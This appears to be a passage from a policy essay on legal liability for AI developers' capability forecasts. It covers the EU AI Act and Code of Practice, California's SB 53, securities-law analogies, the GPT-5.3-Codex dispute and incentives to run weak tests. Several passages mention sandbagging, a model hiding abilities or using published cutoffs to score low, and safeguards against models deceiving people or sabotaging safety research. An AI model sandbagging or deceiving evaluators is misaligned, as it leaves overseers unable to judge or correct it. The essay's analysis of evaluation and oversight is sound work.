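In an ordinary American civil case, a party proves a claim by showing that it is more likely true than not. If Heron fails a test that detects 60% of crossings, there is still about a 50% chance that it has the ability, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. If it fails a test that detects 95% of crossings, the chance is about 11%, and the developer wins despite its false assurance. An honest developer that forecast a 10% chance of a crossing could lose through bad luck.

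Lawmakers can avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that anyone can measure. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than a set amount of computation. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online copy, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, connects this wording to the fact that developers allocate computing power well before training, so they know early that a model will pass the threshold.

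The legal duty to notify depends on a forecast, but an easy one, because the developer is predicting how much computation it will use. A developer that thinks its model is harmless despite that computation can argue for an exception. The Commission rejects the argument if the developer can't demonstrate it, so an uncertain case stays in the systemic-risk class. The notification determines which rules apply to Heron, but it doesn't show whether Heron can break into networks.

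### Forecast liability

A claimant under forecast liability has to prove what the developer knew and believed in January. Whether Heron crossed the threshold hardly matters. The forecasters' 70% estimate would be good evidence that the assurance was misleading, even if Heron turned out to be harmless.

American securities law has long experience with such cases, because companies constantly make predictions to investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements by companies that already file public reports. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if either of two conditions holds:

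- The company labelled the statement as forward-looking and named the important factors that could make it wrong.
- The investors fail to prove that the company actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

The safe harbour therefore protects a sincere but careless forecast, but it does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Investors in these offerings can sue the company under the Securities Act of 1933 if its registration document contains an untrue statement of material fact or a misleading omission, and they do not have to prove intent to deceive. Courts may still protect a forecast that came with specific warnings.

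The US Supreme Court set out separate rules for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). An opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contained a false fact, or if the company left out facts about how it formed the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. The court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company that did consult its lawyers need not mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

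By the same reasoning, a developer that tells investors "we believe Heron will not cross the threshold" could mislead them if it had tested no precursor abilities, or if most of its forecasters disagreed. If only one forecaster disagreed, the developer would not have to report it.

Uncertainty about whether a threshold was crossed can still affect such a case. Some courts have held that a warning that something "may" happen is misleading if it has already happened. Under that reasoning, the wording of Anthropic's share-offering filing would be a problem only if somebody could prove that the company had already met its research threshold.

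The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars frontier AI developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. It is stricter than the safe harbour in this respect, because a sincere but careless forecast would not be exempt.

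The rule less clearly covers a forecast made before training. It applies to statements about a developer's "frontier models", which the California Legislature defined as models "trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in January Heron was only a plan. A court could still apply the rule by reading the forecast as a statement about how the developer manages risk, but a developer could reasonably argue against that reading. The text also doesn't specify who has to prove good faith.

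A single outcome is poor evidence that a forecast was careless, but a long record can be good evidence. Suppose a developer made ten independent forecasts, each giving a model a 10% chance of crossing a threshold, and five of the models crossed. Bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because if the forecasts were accurate, five or more crossings would happen in only about one in 600 such records. However, few developers have made ten comparable forecasts, and weak tests would miss some of the crossings.

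Developers can also avoid the risk by making no forecasts. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a good objection when statements are voluntary, but a law can address it by requiring a forecast, so that silence is also a violation.

### A duty to follow a procedure

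The EU comes close to requiring capability forecasts. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, much like the thresholds in safety frameworks. They also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

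A signatory does not break the Code if its estimate turns out wrong. The AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, is to treat information about future developments as subject to change. But the signatory must keep a safety margin that allows for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so one whose assessments have often been too low should leave more room below the next tier.

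Samwald and colleagues are more demanding about tests. Before release, signatories have to:

- use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that weak elicitation or sandbagging hides an ability
- match the skill at elicitation of the attackers they are worried about, and the tools that the model will have in ordinary use
- give testers enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the score
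- give testers enough time, which for most systemic risks means at least 20 working days.

To prove a breach, the AI Office would look at token budgets, scaffolds and testing schedules, and would not need to know whether the model had the capability. The term "state of the art" is still open to dispute, but outsiders can compare developers' methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did this for eight developers by checking their reported elicitation methods against the Code.

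SB 53 instead holds developers to their own promises. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, and must then comply with it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Amendments had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

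A law that enforces promises companies write for themselves rewards them for writing vague ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with results from 8% to 34%. Most companies attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps, including pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would violate SB 53.

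### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026, and it concerned a precautionary declaration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, treated the company's new coding model as High in cybersecurity. It was OpenAI's first model to pass the cutoffs on all three sets of the company's hacking tests. In one set, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, each of which counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI regards passing all three sets as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it concluded only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

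The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber ability to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

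OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

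A court would have to decide whether treating a model as High has the same consequences as finding that it is High. It would also have to decide whether the framework makes autonomy a separate condition and, if so, whether the model met it.

OpenAI applied a different burden of proof to autonomy than to hacking. It added cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out High hacking ability, but it left out the disputed safeguards because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on proxy tests and its internal experts agreed. It conceded that it had no definitive test for autonomy. Under the rule it used for hacking, it would have needed evidence that the model lacked autonomy before leaving those safeguards out. The system card describes the model's performance on the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Improvement alone doesn't show that the model crossed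 the threshold, and OpenAI may be right about what its framework means. But it explained that meaning in the safety report it released with the model, so nobody could hold it to the explanation before the release.

SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to statements. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its framework, the exception could excuse its claim that it had complied, but the law has no matching exception for failing to comply. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and in February the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. For later models, OpenAI can rewrite the disputed passage, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

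A framework should state which safeguards apply when a developer declares that it cannot rule out a crossing. If that declaration triggers all the legal duties of a confirmed crossing, a cautious developer has a reason to stop making it, but if it triggers none, a developer can announce caution without acting on it.

### How a weak test protects a forecast

Suppose a law fines developers whenever a test contradicts their forecast that a model won't cross a threshold. A developer makes this forecast for a model that it privately gives a 30% chance of crossing, and then runs the test itself. If the model hasn't crossed the threshold, each of the two tests below still reports a crossing 5% of the time.

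| Test | Chance that it contradicts the forecast | Chance of a true crossing if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of crossings | 32% | 2% |
| Detects 40% of crossings | 15.5% | 21% |

Choosing the weaker test halves the developer's risk of a fine and saves it money on testing. The forecast will usually look correct, but about one time in five the model will have crossed the threshold anyway. The developer can weaken the test without falsifying anything, by using a basic scaffold, stopping each attempt at 2 million tokens or building only a few simulated networks. Each choice may look reasonable by itself.

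A larger fine gives the developer more reason to use a weaker test. The weaker test saves it $165,000 on average when the fine is $1 million, and $1.65 million when the fine is $10 million. The law should instead penalise the weak test, whatever its result. If auditors check one model in ten, the penalty for a substandard test has to exceed ten times what the developer gains from it. With the $1 million fine, the penalty would have to exceed $1.65 million, which is more than SB 53 allows for a single violation. If auditors checked one model in five, it would only have to exceed $825,000.

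The commercial motive to avoid declaring a crossing is probably stronger than any fine, because a crossing can delay a release or force a developer to restrict its product. Even so, developers have repeatedly declared crossings that they could not confirm, and OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. These choices are voluntary, however, and a developer under more pressure could choose differently.

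### Settling the rules before training

The most direct remedy is for the developer to commit to a test plan before training starts. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome in advance, as was done for the trial with 153 novices. Heron's plan would fix the networks, the budget, the rule for choosing a scaffold, the guard bands, and what the developer must do if the result is undetermined.

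The plan should also include a rule for combining test results that conflict. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of OpenAI's own cutoffs, but when the security company Irregular tried it on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, it solved none. Without such a rule, a developer can choose the result it prefers after seeing them all.

Current law requires less than this. Under the EU Code, a signatory must finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which can be early in training. But the framework only has to describe the developer's methods at a high level. The detailed account of each test comes in a report around the time of release, when the developer already knows the results.

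Common rules would also stop a developer from setting itself an easy test. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company and a shared way to measure them, so that outsiders could audit the results. They think this is already workable for automated AI research, by comparing the rate of progress with an earlier trend. For biology, they found too little evidence to defend any number, so a law that required one now would make the threshold look more precise than the evidence supports.

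### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with no stake in the forecast has less reason to run weak tests. Under the EU Code, signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search fails, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues require that outside evaluators get the same standard of access, time and resources as the developer's own team. That includes, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its raw reasoning. An evaluator with only the public version may measure its filters rather than the model's capabilities.

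SB 53 is much weaker on outside evaluation. A large developer has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

Outside evaluators may not be independent, because they need the developer's permission to test its next model and the developer can choose evaluators who tend to find little. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning evaluators from an approved list and paying them from a fee on developers.

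### Reopening the verdict and keeping records

A better scaffold can reveal an ability months after release, so a verdict should not be final. Signatories to the EU Code have to update their risk report if the model gains new tools or uses more computation, or if evaluation methods improve enough to cast doubt on the earlier assessment. For their most capable models, they usually have to update it at least every six months. Evidence from use can also help. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office discussed using information on models' real-world behavior to support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

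Reopening a verdict should affect safeguards and penalties differently. If a new scaffold takes Heron over the threshold a year later, the developer should add the safeguards immediately, because the danger is the same however it arose. But the developer should be fined only if the original test fell short of the methods available at the time, which did not include the new scaffold. To check this, a regulator needs the old weights and test environment as well as the old scores.

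Records serve the same purpose for the forecast. Once people know that a model crossed the threshold, the crossing tends to seem obvious, and only documents from the time of the forecast can show what was reasonable then. A useful record would contain each forecaster's probability, the evidence they had, the test they expected and any objections. EU signatories have to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and keep track of their key decisions. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any material they redact from published documents, which covers a forecast only if it was in such a document.

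A forecaster who expects a lawyer to read the file may put the chance of crossing a threshold at 20% when they believe it is 40%, or may record no forecast. Lawmakers could bar the use of a wrong forecast as proof of fault if the developer filed it confidentially before training. They could still penalise falsified or missing records.

### Cost, secrecy and tests that go out of date

Developers object that these requirements are expensive, and much of the expense comes from building tests and paying experts. At AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt with 50 million tokens, five attempts by Heron on each of 400 networks would cost about $20,000. Building 400 realistic networks would cost far more, and so would paying experts to judge attack plans. The delay may be the largest burden, since 20 working days is a long wait for a company that releases models every few weeks. The requirements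 are also harder on smaller companies, and the EU Code lets them file less detailed reports. A shared set of tests would spread the expense among developers.

The need for secrecy is harder to deal with. A published test can end up in a model's training data, and a sandbagging model can use a published cutoff to decide how low to score. Details of a test for biological weapons could even help an attacker. The developer can instead give the plan to a regulator in confidence and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The public could later verify that the plan hadn't changed, but would have to trust the regulator's judgment that it was good. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the full risk report, except for anything national security law requires the developer to remove, while the public gets at most a summary.

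A plan can also go out of date before the model is finished. METR's task suite became unreliable for the strongest models within months of its January expansion, and a developer bound to that suite would have gotten a meaningless number. Requiring "state of the art" methods avoids this, but then the parties have to argue about what the state of the art was. A workable compromise is to fix a minimum test and let the developer add to it or replace parts of it, as long as the developer records each change and the reason for it before anyone sees the model's results. If the fixed test saturates and no replacement is ready, the verdict should be undetermined and the safeguards for that verdict should apply, which gives the developer a reason to build a harder test in time.
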